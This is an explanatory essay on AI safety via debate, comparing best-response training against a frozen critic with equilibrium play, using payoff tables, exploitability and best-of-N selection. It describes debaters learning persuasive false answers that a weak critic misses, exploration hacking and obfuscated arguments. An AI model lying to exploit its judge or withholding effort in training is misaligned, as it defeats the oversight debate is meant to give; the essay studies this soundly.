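# Best response versus equilibrium in training AI debaters

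## What do "best response" and "equilibrium" mean in a debate between two AIs?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people can't reliably check. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. The hope is that a judge who wouldn't have spotted a flaw in an answer can recognise it once a capable opponent points it out.

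Debate in this sense is a training procedure, although people also run debates between finished models to get better answers. In the original proposal, the debate can stop when training ends, and the deployed model answers without debating. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes continuing the debate in deployment with no human involved, and trusting the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw. Either way, the result depends on what the models learned to do in training.

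In game theory, a best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against one particular opponent, while an equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing alone. The theoretical case for debate rests on equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer would have to make before relying on debate training, and the first claim in that argument is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the game. Much practical work instead improves one debater against a fixed opponent, which yields at most a best response. A debater's best response is sometimes also its equilibrium strategy, but the two can be opposite behaviours, even in a game with only four outcomes.

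### The game and its two forms

In the two-answer form of debate, which Irving and colleagues start from, both models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole transcript and decides who won. Each model tries to maximise its probability of winning, and since one model's win is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

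In an example from "AI safety via debate", two models, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither model is assigned a side, and both may give the same answer if they think it is the best one.

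In the proposer-critic form of debate, the proposer gives and defends the only answer, and the critic argues that it is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the proposer submits a large code change and the critic reviews it. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic attacks one library call in the trace. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. A human can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the code change.

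The incentives differ slightly between the forms. A critic gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the answer, even if the answer is correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained Google models to debate mathematics problems and tried two prompts for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, and the other told it to make the strongest case against the solution. The reward rule was the same under both, so a critic that followed the first prompt and endorsed a correct solution gave up reward.

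In the proposer-critic form, the payoff is the probability that the judge rules for the proposer, which the proposer tries to maximise and the critic tries to minimise. Kenton and colleagues estimate it by asking the judge model for eight independent verdicts. If six favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting half a point from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's preferences, so the equilibria are the same. The experiment also penalised debaters for breaking format and length rules, without giving their opponents a matching reward. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied debate with off-the-shelf models in 2026, calculates the payoff more directly from the judge model's probabilities. The judge must answer "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct, and the payoff is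 the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Experimenters normally freeze the judge, so its behaviour doesn't change while the debaters train. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters, who saw the whole image, chose which pixels to reveal. Irving and colleagues trained the classifier beforehand and then froze it. They argue that training it together with the debaters would have spoiled the test, because joint training requires someone to know the truth during the game, and debate is meant to work without that. Kenton and colleagues also froze their judge while a stronger model learned both debating roles.

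A frozen judge is part of the rules of the game, like the scoring system in a sport. If the judge is biased toward long critiques, then a long critique is a good move, and the remedy is to change the game. Kenton and colleagues did this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. Replacing the judge with a better one also changes the game, and possibly its equilibrium. The instructions given to the debaters affect how they play at the start of training, but not which moves the judge rewards.

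### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player writes next for every question and every transcript so far. A language model's strategy is its whole policy, and any single debate is one sample from it. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a strategy as a function from the question and the earlier messages to the next message. The questions come at random from some distribution, and the payoff is averaged over them, so a debater can be very close to optimal and still play badly on a small share of questions. Buhl and colleagues accept this and ask for debaters that play their optimal strategies most of the time.

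A player with a mixed strategy chooses at random among plans. Suppose a critic has time to check only half of a proof, and the proposer can put a gap in either half. If the critic always checks the first half, the proposer will hide the gap in the second, so the critic has to choose unpredictably. Language models sample their words, so they can randomise easily, though getting the proportions right may be harder.

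Write u(p, c) for the payoff when the proposer plays strategy p and the critic plays c. A best response for the proposer to a given critic c is any strategy that reaches

max over p of u(p, c)

and a best response for the critic to a given proposer p is any strategy that reaches

min over c of u(p, c).

Each line holds the opponent's strategy constant. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, a paper on board games and poker, that fixing one player turns a two-player game into an ordinary single-agent problem. The fixed player becomes part of the environment, so standard reinforcement learning applies. This is a large part of the appeal of training against a frozen opponent.

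An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair (p\*, c\*) in which each strategy is a best response to the other. In symbols, for every alternative p and c,

u(p, c\*) ≤ u(p\*, c\*) ≤ u(p\*, c).

The left half of this condition means that the proposer can't raise the payoff by changing only its own strategy, and the right half means that the critic can't lower the payoff by changing only its own.

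In a zero-sum game there is another way to arrive at the same pair. Let the proposer be pessimistic and pick the strategy whose worst case is best, and let the critic do likewise. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that in a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies allowed, the payoff that the proposer can guarantee is exactly the payoff to which the critic can hold the proposer down:

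max over p of (min over c of u(p, c)) = min over c of (max over p of u(p, c)) = v.

The number v is the value of the game. Debates have a length limit and models write from a finite vocabulary, so the finiteness condition holds, though the number of possible strategies is very large.

The theorem makes equilibrium an attractive target for safety work because an equilibrium proposer gets at least v against any critic, including critics it never faced in training. Against a weak critic, though, it may get less than a best response would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their 2025 results for a leader-follower version of the game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other best-responds to it, because their proof can construct the second player's strategy only once the first player's is fixed. The theorem implies that committing first is no disadvantage in a zero-sum game if the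 leader may use a mixed strategy, since its best commitment secures the same value v.

Irving and colleagues give two reasons for speaking of equilibrium, even though "optimal play" would seem to be enough for a debate in which players take turns and see everything, as in chess. First, some versions of debate have simultaneous turns. Second, a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one with hidden information.

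### Two answers, two critics

In this example, the proposer has two strategies. It can give an honest answer or a false one written to be persuasive. The critic also has two. A generic critic writes objections that would fit almost any answer, while a checking critic works through the answer and looks for the actual error. Each entry is a payoff, the probability that the judge rules for the proposer. The numbers are invented but not unusual.

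| | Generic critic | Checking critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Persuasive false answer | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The false answer does better than the honest one against the generic critic, 0.9 to 0.7, because its writer can say whatever the judge likes to hear and vague objections don't hurt it. Against the checking critic, the false answer falls to 0.2, because the critic finds the error and shows it to the judge. The honest answer also does slightly worse against the checking critic, because the judge sometimes mistakes a careful objection for a refutation.

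If we freeze the generic critic and train the proposer against it, the proposer's best response is the false answer. The optimisation has worked correctly, because the false answer has the highest payoff against that critic.

The equilibrium is in the opposite corner, where the proposer is honest and the critic checks. Checking lowers the proposer's payoff whether the answer is honest (0.6 instead of 0.7) or false (0.2 instead of 0.9), so a critic that is free to choose will check. Against a checking critic, the proposer gets 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.2 for the false one, so it prefers honesty. Neither player then gains by changing strategy alone. The worst-case calculation gives the same result. The honest answer guarantees the proposer 0.6 and the false answer only 0.2, while the checking critic concedes at most 0.6 and the generic critic up to 0.9. The best guarantee for each player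 is therefore 0.6, which is the value of the game.

An honest proposer scores 0.7 against the generic critic, while a proposer who gave a false answer would score 0.9. Someone who looked only at win rates against that critic would conclude that the honest proposer was the worse debater.

Suppose instead that the critic checks carefully in a share q of debates and is generic in the rest. The honest answer then earns 0.7 − 0.1q and the false one earns 0.9 − 0.7q. The two are equal at q = 1/3, and below that lying is still the best response. So in this game a frozen opponent need not be perfect to produce an honest proposer, but it does have to check carefully in more than a third of debates. The threshold will differ by task and judge, and whether a given frozen critic meets it is an empirical question.

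### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from being safe against everyone. For one player it is the shortfall of the worst-case payoff from the value of the game, a definition that *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) also gives, player by player:

exploitability of p = v − min over c of u(p, c)

exploitability of c = max over p of u(p, c) − v

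The false answer gets 0.2 in its worst case, so its exploitability is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The generic critic concedes 0.9 in its worst case, so its exploitability is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The honest answer and the checking critic both have an exploitability of 0.

For a pair of strategies, Abe and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, add the two shortfalls. The false answer with the generic critic, which is where training against that frozen critic ends up, comes to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The equilibrium pair comes to 0. When one adds the shortfalls, v cancels out and leaves

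max over p′ of u(p′, c) − min over c′ of u(p, c′)

which here is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 again. This is convenient, since nobody knows the value of a realistic debate game, while a pair's exploitability requires only two best responses. (Finding those is hard enough.)

Papers define exploitability differently, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Timbers and colleagues call the sum NashConv and use "exploitability" for half of it, which is the average over the two players. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average. By this definition, the pair above has an exploitability of 0.35.

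Best response, equilibrium and exploitability are defined by the payoffs the judge sets, not by truth. The honest answer has zero exploitability in the table because this judge usually rejects the false answer when shown a careful critique of it. If the false answer had a payoff of 0.8 against the checking critic, the equilibrium would be a false answer with zero exploitability.

### Freezing the opponent, the judge or both

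If both the opponent and the judge are frozen, the debater in training faces a fixed scoring function, and training pushes it towards a best response. In the table, that is the false answer, at 0.9. Removing the critic gives a simpler case of this, which Arcadia Alignment uses as its baseline and describes as equivalent to training directly on the judge's reward. Picking the best of several sampled answers against a fixed critic and judge also moves towards a best response, although the model's weights don't change.

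One can also freeze the proposer and train the critic. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing a finished proposer this way, by training the critic further and seeing whether the proposer's reward drops much. The reward of a proposer that gives the false answer would fall from 0.9 to 0.2 once the generic critic learned to check, while an honest proposer's would fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

If only the judge is frozen, both debaters learn and the payoffs in the table stay fixed. Training starts with the honest answer and the generic critic, where the proposer's payoff is 0.7. The proposer learns to lie, which raises its payoff to 0.9. The critic then learns to check, which lowers it to 0.2. The proposer returns to honesty, which raises it to 0.6, and play stops there because neither side can gain by changing its move. This kind of training aims for the equilibrium of one fixed game. Reaching it is harder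 than this four-cell example suggests, and in some other games the players keep cycling through the same moves.

If only the opponent is frozen and the judge keeps learning, the payoffs change. Suppose extra training makes the judge harder to fool, so that the reward for the false answer against the generic critic falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Honesty, at 0.7, is now the best response, even though the critic hasn't improved. Because the proposer's reward changes as the judge learns, where the proposer ends up depends on what the judge is learning from. Correct labels would make the judge harder to fool, but there may be nobody who can supply them for the questions debate is meant for.

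## Why does the argument for honesty need equilibrium play?

Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the single claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. Where it holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. That result depends on further premises, one of which can be false when the opponent is frozen.

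### The argument, premise by premise

The claim is easiest to see in a debate about how many primes there are below some huge number x. The proposer states a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the critic names that half. The proposer then has to split that half in the same way, and this repeats until the two disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. A lying proposer has to defend a wrong count at every step, while the critic only has to identify the half that contains the error.

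The critic must also have the ability and the incentive to refute the lie. The zero-sum reward is meant to provide the incentive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance, and the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. Ensuring that the critic is able to refute the lie is harder. A much stronger debater may tell lies that the other can't refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both. A critic may also withhold a refutation despite the reward. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them.

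Finally, the judge has to rule for the critic when the critic is right. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and Irving and colleagues leave open whether human judges are good enough. The theorems on debate avoid this problem by assuming that human judgement is correct on simple enough questions.

If all of this holds, the critic refutes any lie, the judge accepts the refutation and the liar loses, so a proposer that plays to win tells the truth. The argument needs equilibrium to ensure that the critic produces the refutation, because the claim about lying implies only that one exists and isn't too hard to find. At equilibrium the critic plays a best response, so it already produces the refutation if it can lower the payoff by doing so. A frozen critic can do only what it could when its training stopped. If it misses some kind of lie, nothing in the game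 corrects it, and a proposer in training has a reason to find that kind of lie.

### Questions on which lying is easier

Equilibrium play doesn't help if the central claim is false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to an accurate answer. They construct toy debates that fail this test, in which each side reveals a limited number of facts to a judge who updates correctly on them. Suppose the question is whether ten conditions all hold, each of them a coin flip as far as the judge knows, and each debater may reveal five facts. If all ten hold, the honest debater reveals five of them, the liar reveals five irrelevant facts, and the judge gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 32. The liar wins even though both debaters argued as well as they could. More rounds would fix this case, since an honest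 debater with ten turns could show that all ten conditions hold.

More rounds don't always help. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a liar who claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The liar divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains one. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. But the critic would have to factor the number to find out which, and that is infeasible for large enough numbers. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument has a flaw but neither can locate it. The prime-counting debate above avoids the problem only because Irving and colleagues allow their debaters unlimited computing power.

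Theorists have since proposed protocols that change the rules of the game to deal with obfuscation. These protocols differ in what they require of the critic, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to freeze it.

### A guarantee against every opponent

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the proposer to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. In one example, the proposer follows a written plan to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Wherever the plan requires human judgement, the proposer states a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a given study. The critic can stop the debate at any step. Human raters then judge that one study, and the proposer wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to the stated probability. If the critic never stops the debate,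 the proposer's result stands.

The theorem about this protocol has two halves. If the proposer's claim is true, there is a proposer strategy p\* such that

u(p\*, c) ≥ 3/5 for every critic c.

If the claim is false, there is a critic strategy c\* such that

u(p, c\*) ≤ 2/5 for every proposer p.

"Every" includes opponents with unlimited computing power, while p\* and c\* run in a practical amount of time. How much time they need depends on how much the result changes when human judgements change slightly. The bounds are 3/5 and 2/5 because human judgement varies, and even an honest run of the plan may reach the right answer only about two thirds of the time. If people always gave the same verdict on the same question, the honest side would win every time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result also widens the gap between the two bounds.

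The proposer is honest at equilibrium because it gets more for a true claim than for a false one. On a true claim, the proposer can guarantee itself 3/5, so the value of the game is at least 3/5. On a false claim, the critic can hold the proposer to at most 2/5, so the value is at most 2/5. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the proposer exactly the game's value, so true claims do better whichever equilibrium the players reach.

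Irving and colleagues approximated the same kind of test in their pixel experiment. They made one debater honest and the other a liar, and had the liar try all nine wrong digits for each image, winning if any of them worked. Both debaters searched through possible continuations of the game, with 10,000 simulated playouts per move, instead of using a trained model, which comes closer to optimal play. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the judge saw six pixels, while the same judge recognised only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. A single fixed liar would have been easier to beat, and the result would have been less informative.

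### One critic instead of every critic

Now fix one critic, c₀, and train a proposer until it reaches a best response, p₀. Training then delivers

u(p₀, c₀) ≥ u(p, c₀) for every proposer p.

The word "every" now applies to the proposer's own alternatives. The inequality includes only one critic, so it implies nothing about how p₀ would do against any other.

Half of the 2023 theorem still holds when the critic is frozen at c₀. The honest strategy earns at least 3/5 on a true claim, because c₀ is one of the critics that the first bound covers. The second bound limits what lying can earn, but it holds only for c\*, and there is no guarantee that c₀ plays like c\*, so freezing a weak critic removes that limit. A proposer that can choose which answer to defend will compare the 3/5 or more it earns for the truth with what its best lie earns against c₀, which could be 9/10.

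One can see the same thing in the notation that Irving and colleagues borrow from complexity theory. Write H(q, x, y) for the judge's verdict on question q after the proposer says x and the critic replies y. The proposer wins a two-move debate under optimal play if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, if some x survives every possible reply. With a frozen critic the condition becomes

∃x H(q, x, c₀(x)).

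The formula no longer contains "for every", and c₀ is now in effect part of the judge. Irving and colleagues associate formulas of this second type with ordinary reinforcement learning, which can reach only answers that the judge can check once it sees them. A judge with a helpful critic may check answers much better than a judge alone, but it is still a fixed judge.

The order of the quantifiers also differs between protocols. For prover-estimator debate, their 2025 protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee on false answers in the form "for every proposer there is a critic". In this protocol the critic assigns probabilities to the proposer's subclaims, and the proof constructs a suitable critic by repeatedly playing the proposer against itself. A different proposer may need a different critic. A critic that handles today's proposer perfectly, and is then frozen, comes with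 no guarantee against the proposer that the next thousand training steps produce. (The minimax theorem doesn't remove this dependence, because the critic can't mix freely over all strategies: it has a limited budget of computation and spends it on consulting the particular proposer it faces.)

This also affects how to read a training curve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that under their protocol the proposer's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded, since a proposer that often answers wrongly can't earn the full amount. That inference holds only if the critic plays close to its best response. Against a weak frozen critic, an honest proposer and a skilled liar would both earn a high payoff.

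*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) restores the stronger order for the same class of problems. Suppose the proposer claims that most papers in a field support some assumption, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If the majority claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly listed. A critic that picks a listed paper at random then has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a wrongly listed one, even if it doesn't know which ones they are. If the proposer had listed only 50 papers out of 99, a single wrongly listed paper could overturn the majority and random picking would rarely find it, so the rules let the critic reject such a fragile argument outright.

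When claims rest on further claims, the critic repeats the random choice at each level. With three levels like the one above, it catches a liar with probability at least 1/64 in one debate. That is low, but an honest proposer with a sturdy argument never loses, so repeated debates can distinguish the two. A liar who had to win 300 debates in a row would succeed less than 1% of the time.

The critic's recipe doesn't depend on the proposer's strategy, so a critic that follows it can stay frozen permanently. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. They expect training towards dominant strategies to be much more stable, though their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

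Even if honesty is a dominant strategy, training against a bad frozen critic may not produce it. Such a critic might ignore the recipe and always pick the first subclaim. An honest proposer wins every debate against it, but so does a liar who keeps the first subclaim true. Both strategies are best responses to this critic, and the payoffs don't determine which one training produces.

### When a frozen critic is good enough

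A best response is honest whenever the best honest answer scores higher against the frozen critic than the best lie does. In the four-cell game from the introduction, the critic had to check carefully in more than a third of debates for this to hold. This condition can be met without equilibrium, so a developer with a strong enough critic could reasonably keep it frozen.

It is hard to know how often a critic will catch the "best lie" before training a proposer to find it. An untrained proposer makes ordinary mistakes, and a critic that catches 95% of them may look more than adequate. Training then pushes the proposer towards the 5% that the critic misses, so the relevant catch rate is the one against lies optimised against that critic.

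Kenton and colleagues cite two results from 2026 that suggest fixed critics are sometimes enough when the optimisation is mild. Gould and colleagues found that adding rounds of critique improved accuracy, while optimising the critic further added little. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without any training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second result fits the view that a frozen critic is a component of the judge, since a critic that can't classify answers better than the judge has little to contribute.

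### A best response to an equilibrium opponent

Training a proposer against a frozen critic can fail even if the critic was first trained to equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is an example. The game has a single equilibrium, as *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) notes, in which each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. Against an opponent who plays this way, every strategy wins, draws and loses equally often, so every strategy is a best response, including "always rock". But an opponent who is free to adapt will respond to "always rock" by switching to paper and winning every round.

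Ties of this kind are a general feature of mixed equilibria. According to *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, all the moves that a player uses with positive probability in such an equilibrium have the same expected payoff. Unlike best responses, equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game can be safely recombined. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out that pairing a strategy from one equilibrium with an opposing strategy from another gives another equilibrium.

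The same thing can happen in a debate, where it can affect honesty. In the invented payoffs below, a rhetorical critic attacks any answer with confident generalities, while a checking critic looks for a specific error. Unlike in the earlier example, checking is the weaker move against an honest answer, because a correct answer has no error to find.

| | Rhetorical critic | Checking critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
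| Honest answer | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| False answer | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Neither critic is best against both answers, so the equilibrium is mixed. The critic checks in 37.5% of debates, the proposer is honest in 87.5%, and the value of the game is about 0.64. (The remaining lies are there because this judge gives some weight to empty rhetoric.)

If we freeze that equilibrium critic and train a new proposer against it, an honest answer earns 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.375 and a false one earns 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.375, both of which equal 0.6375. The new proposer has no reason to prefer honesty, and lying every time is a best response. That strategy would earn only 0.2 against a critic that always checked, but the frozen critic won't start checking more. In the original equilibrium, the proposer's lying stays at one debate in eight because the critic can adapt. If lies became any more common, the critic would gain by checking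 more often. Freezing the critic removes that pressure, even though its checking rate was right when it was frozen.

### When the critic replies last

In rock-paper-scissors the players move at the same time. In most debates the critic reads the proposal first, and this can remove the problem. Suppose the critic gives its best reply to each proposal it sees. A proposal x then earns

min over y of u(x, y),

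and a proposer that best-responds to this critic picks the x that reaches

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)).

This is the worst-case calculation that defines an equilibrium strategy for the proposer. So against a critic that always replies optimally, a best response is also a minimax choice, and freezing such a critic does no harm. In the table above, a critic that could recognise each type of answer would use rhetoric on honest answers and check false ones. The proposer would get 0.6 for honesty and 0.2 for lying, so it would always be honest.

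Recognizing a false answer on sight is a demanding condition, because a critic may see the whole answer and still be unable to tell whether it is false without doing the check. The critic then has to decide how often to check without knowing whether the answer is false, so the equilibrium is mixed again.

The critic also has to reply well to proposals it rarely sees. Equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that no lie earn more against the critic than honesty does. The critic can still answer some lies so poorly that they earn just as much. Game theorists call the stricter condition, that play be optimal after every possible move, subgame perfection. A critic trained mostly on honest proposals may well not meet it, because it gets little practice at refuting lies.

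Speaking last is also an advantage in itself. The maximum over x of the minimum over y is never larger than the minimum over y of the maximum over x, so a debater does at least as well moving second as moving first. Kovařík and Carey use this to test whether a debate leads to accurate answers. In their model, some questions have a range of optimal answers. The width of that range limits how much can depend on who speaks first, and the worst-case error is at least half the width. So if swapping the order of two strong debaters changes their payoffs a lot, the debate probably isn't leading to accurate answers.

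In a longer debate, the value of an opening proposal depends on best play in every later turn. If the proposer may answer the critique, the two-move formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z), and a second critique adds another "for every". If a frozen critic writes excellent first critiques but handles rebuttals badly, the proposer can still win with a false answer by conceding little in the opening and beating the critic in the rebuttal.

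## What does choosing the best of N outputs approximate?

In best-of-N sampling, an experimenter draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. Several well-known debate experiments used this method to strengthen their debaters, partly to approximate training with less compute. What the method approximates depends mostly on what the experimenter uses as the opponent when scoring the outputs.

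### Selecting a speech

For a debater that is about to speak, the procedure has three steps.

1. The debater model writes N candidate speeches, all from the same prompt.
2. The experimenter adds each candidate to the transcript, puts something in the opponent's place, and asks the judge (or a model prompted like the judge) how likely the debater is to win. The opponent's part can be a speech from a frozen model or just a placeholder sentence.
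3. The candidate with the highest score goes into the debate, and the experimenter discards the rest.

Choosing the best of N outputs requires a score finer than yes-or-no verdicts. Arcadia Alignment points out that if the judge gave only five such verdicts per candidate, many candidates could tie at five out of five, and the scores couldn't be used to choose among them.

In the four-cell game from the introduction, the false answer always earns 0.9 against the generic critic and the honest answer 0.7, so selection against that critic returns the false answer whenever the sample contains at least one. If the base model, meaning the model before selection, gives the false answer 10% of the time, the chance that ten samples are all honest is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Best-of-10 therefore gives the false answer about 65% of the time, and best-of-20 about 88%.

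| Samples drawn | Share of false answers | Payoff against generic critic | Payoff against checking critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Full best response | 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

An experimenter who scores against the generic critic sees only the third column, where the scores improve. The fourth column shows the same proposer's score if the critic learned to check. Since the value of this game is 0.6, the proposer's exploitability rises from 0.04 with one sample to 0.26 with ten and 0.35 with twenty.

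With the checking critic in the scoring step, the same procedure favors true answers instead. It selects a false answer only if all the samples are false, which for ten samples happens once in ten billion tries. The frozen opponent determines whether selection favors true or false answers, and a larger N strengthens the effect.

### How far selection moves the model

Suppose there is a pool of K equally likely outputs, ranked from 1 (the lowest score) to K (the highest), and we draw n of them with replacement. The chance that every draw has rank r or lower is (r/K)^n. The chance that every draw has rank r − 1 or lower is ((r−1)/K)^n. The best draw has rank exactly r in the cases that make up the difference:

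P(rank r) = (r/K)^n − ((r−1)/K)^n

Arcadia Alignment applies this formula to pools of 50 solutions per question, so it can calculate the effect of any n from a single set of samples. With K = 50 and n = 10, the top solution's chance of selection rises from 2% to 18%, while the chance for a solution in the middle of the ranking drops to about 1 in 3,000. There is an 89% chance that the selected solution is one of the top ten. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the formula to outputs that aren't equally likely by replacing r/K with the probability that the base model produces something scoring no higher than the output in question.

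Selection can't make an output more than n times as likely as it was in a single sample, because the output has only n chances to turn up. For example, if the base model tells a certain winning lie once in 10,000 samples, an even chance of selecting that lie requires about 7,000 samples per question.

The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the new policy, one takes the logarithm of how much more likely that output has become, and then averages. With natural logarithms the unit is called a nat. For best-of-n, many papers use the formula

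log n − (n−1)/n,

which gives about 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 2.0 nats at n = 20. In other words, a typical selected output is about four times as likely under best-of-10 as under the base model, and about eight times as likely under best-of-20. Because the formula grows with the logarithm of n, each doubling of the sampling cost buys only a little more change.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound; earlier papers had assumed it was exact. It is nearly exact when the model rarely repeats an output, so it should be close for full-length speeches, which seldom repeat word for word. When outputs do repeat, the formula is too high. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The four-cell game also has only two answers, and its true divergence is about 0.9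 nats for best-of-10 and 1.7 for best-of-20.

The selected output beats a fresh sample from the base model at most n/(n+1) of the time, as measured by the scorer. For best-of-10, that limit is 91%, because each of the eleven samples is equally likely to be the best, and the selected output is chosen from ten of them.

### A best response with a penalty for change

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Write u(y) for the payoff of output y against the frozen opponent, π for the base policy and μ for the new one. The aim is then to find the μ that maximises

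E_μ[u(y)] − β KL(μ‖π),

where E_μ is the average over outputs of the new policy and β is the price of moving away from the base model. The solution reweights the base policy:

π_β(y) = π(y) exp(u(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof. Rearranging the definition of π_β gives u(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, most of it cancels and leaves

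β log Z − β KL(μ‖π_β).

The first term doesn't depend on μ. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when μ equals π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. When β is large, π_β stays close to the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, π_β approaches an ordinary best response among the outputs the base model can produce, with all the probability on the highest-scoring one.

In the four-cell game, reweighting multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(0.2/β). This gives 65% false answers at β = 0.071, the same as best-of-10, and 88% at β = 0.048, the same as best-of-20. With only two answers, some β always matches best-of-N because a single number describes the whole policy.

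With three or more possible answers, best-of-n usually matches reweighting only approximately. Beirami and colleagues consider a model that gives its worst answer with probability 0.3, its middle answer with 0.6 and its best with 0.1. Best-of-n and reweighting produce clearly different mixtures of the three, but for the same divergence from the base model they win almost equally often. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has a less favourable example, in which the best answer has a base probability of 5% and scores far above the other two. In this case, best-of-n falls well short of the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence until n reaches about 50. The paper proposes drawing n outputs and choosing one at random with weights exp(u/β). The divergence between this procedure and the reweighted distribution π_β shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

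Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-N and the penalised optimum become equivalent in the limit of long outputs, assuming that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Neither is true of a debate speech, where one well-chosen quotation can decide the verdict. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to models whose next token depends on earlier ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds experimental support. It replaced best-of-N with reweighting over 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, and the scaling of reward had the same form under both.

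For debate, I think the most important difference is that best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, while reweighting also uses their size.

Suppose the judge preferred the false answer only slightly, scoring it 0.71 and the true answer 0.70. Best-of-10 would still return the false answer 65% of the time, whereas reweighting at β = 0.071 would do so only 11% of the time. A small but consistent bias in the judge therefore affects best-of-N as much as a large one, unless noise in the scores hides it.

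Game theorists use almost the same formula to describe players who make mistakes. In a logit quantal response, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/β), so better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. The penalised best response takes its starting weights from the base model, whereas the standard quantal response starts with equal weights on all actions. With equal weights and β = 0.071, a player in the four-cell game would give the false answer 94% of the time instead of 65%. Here β represents the strength of the tie to the base model, whereas in game theory it represents noise in a person's choices.

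In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built an equilibrium concept on this idea, in which each player makes a quantal response to the other's quantal response. In best-of-N against a frozen opponent, the opponent doesn't adjust. Best-of-N therefore approximates a limited best response to whatever served as the opponent during scoring, and it can choose only among outputs the base model already produces. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update can make an initially rare behaviour more common.

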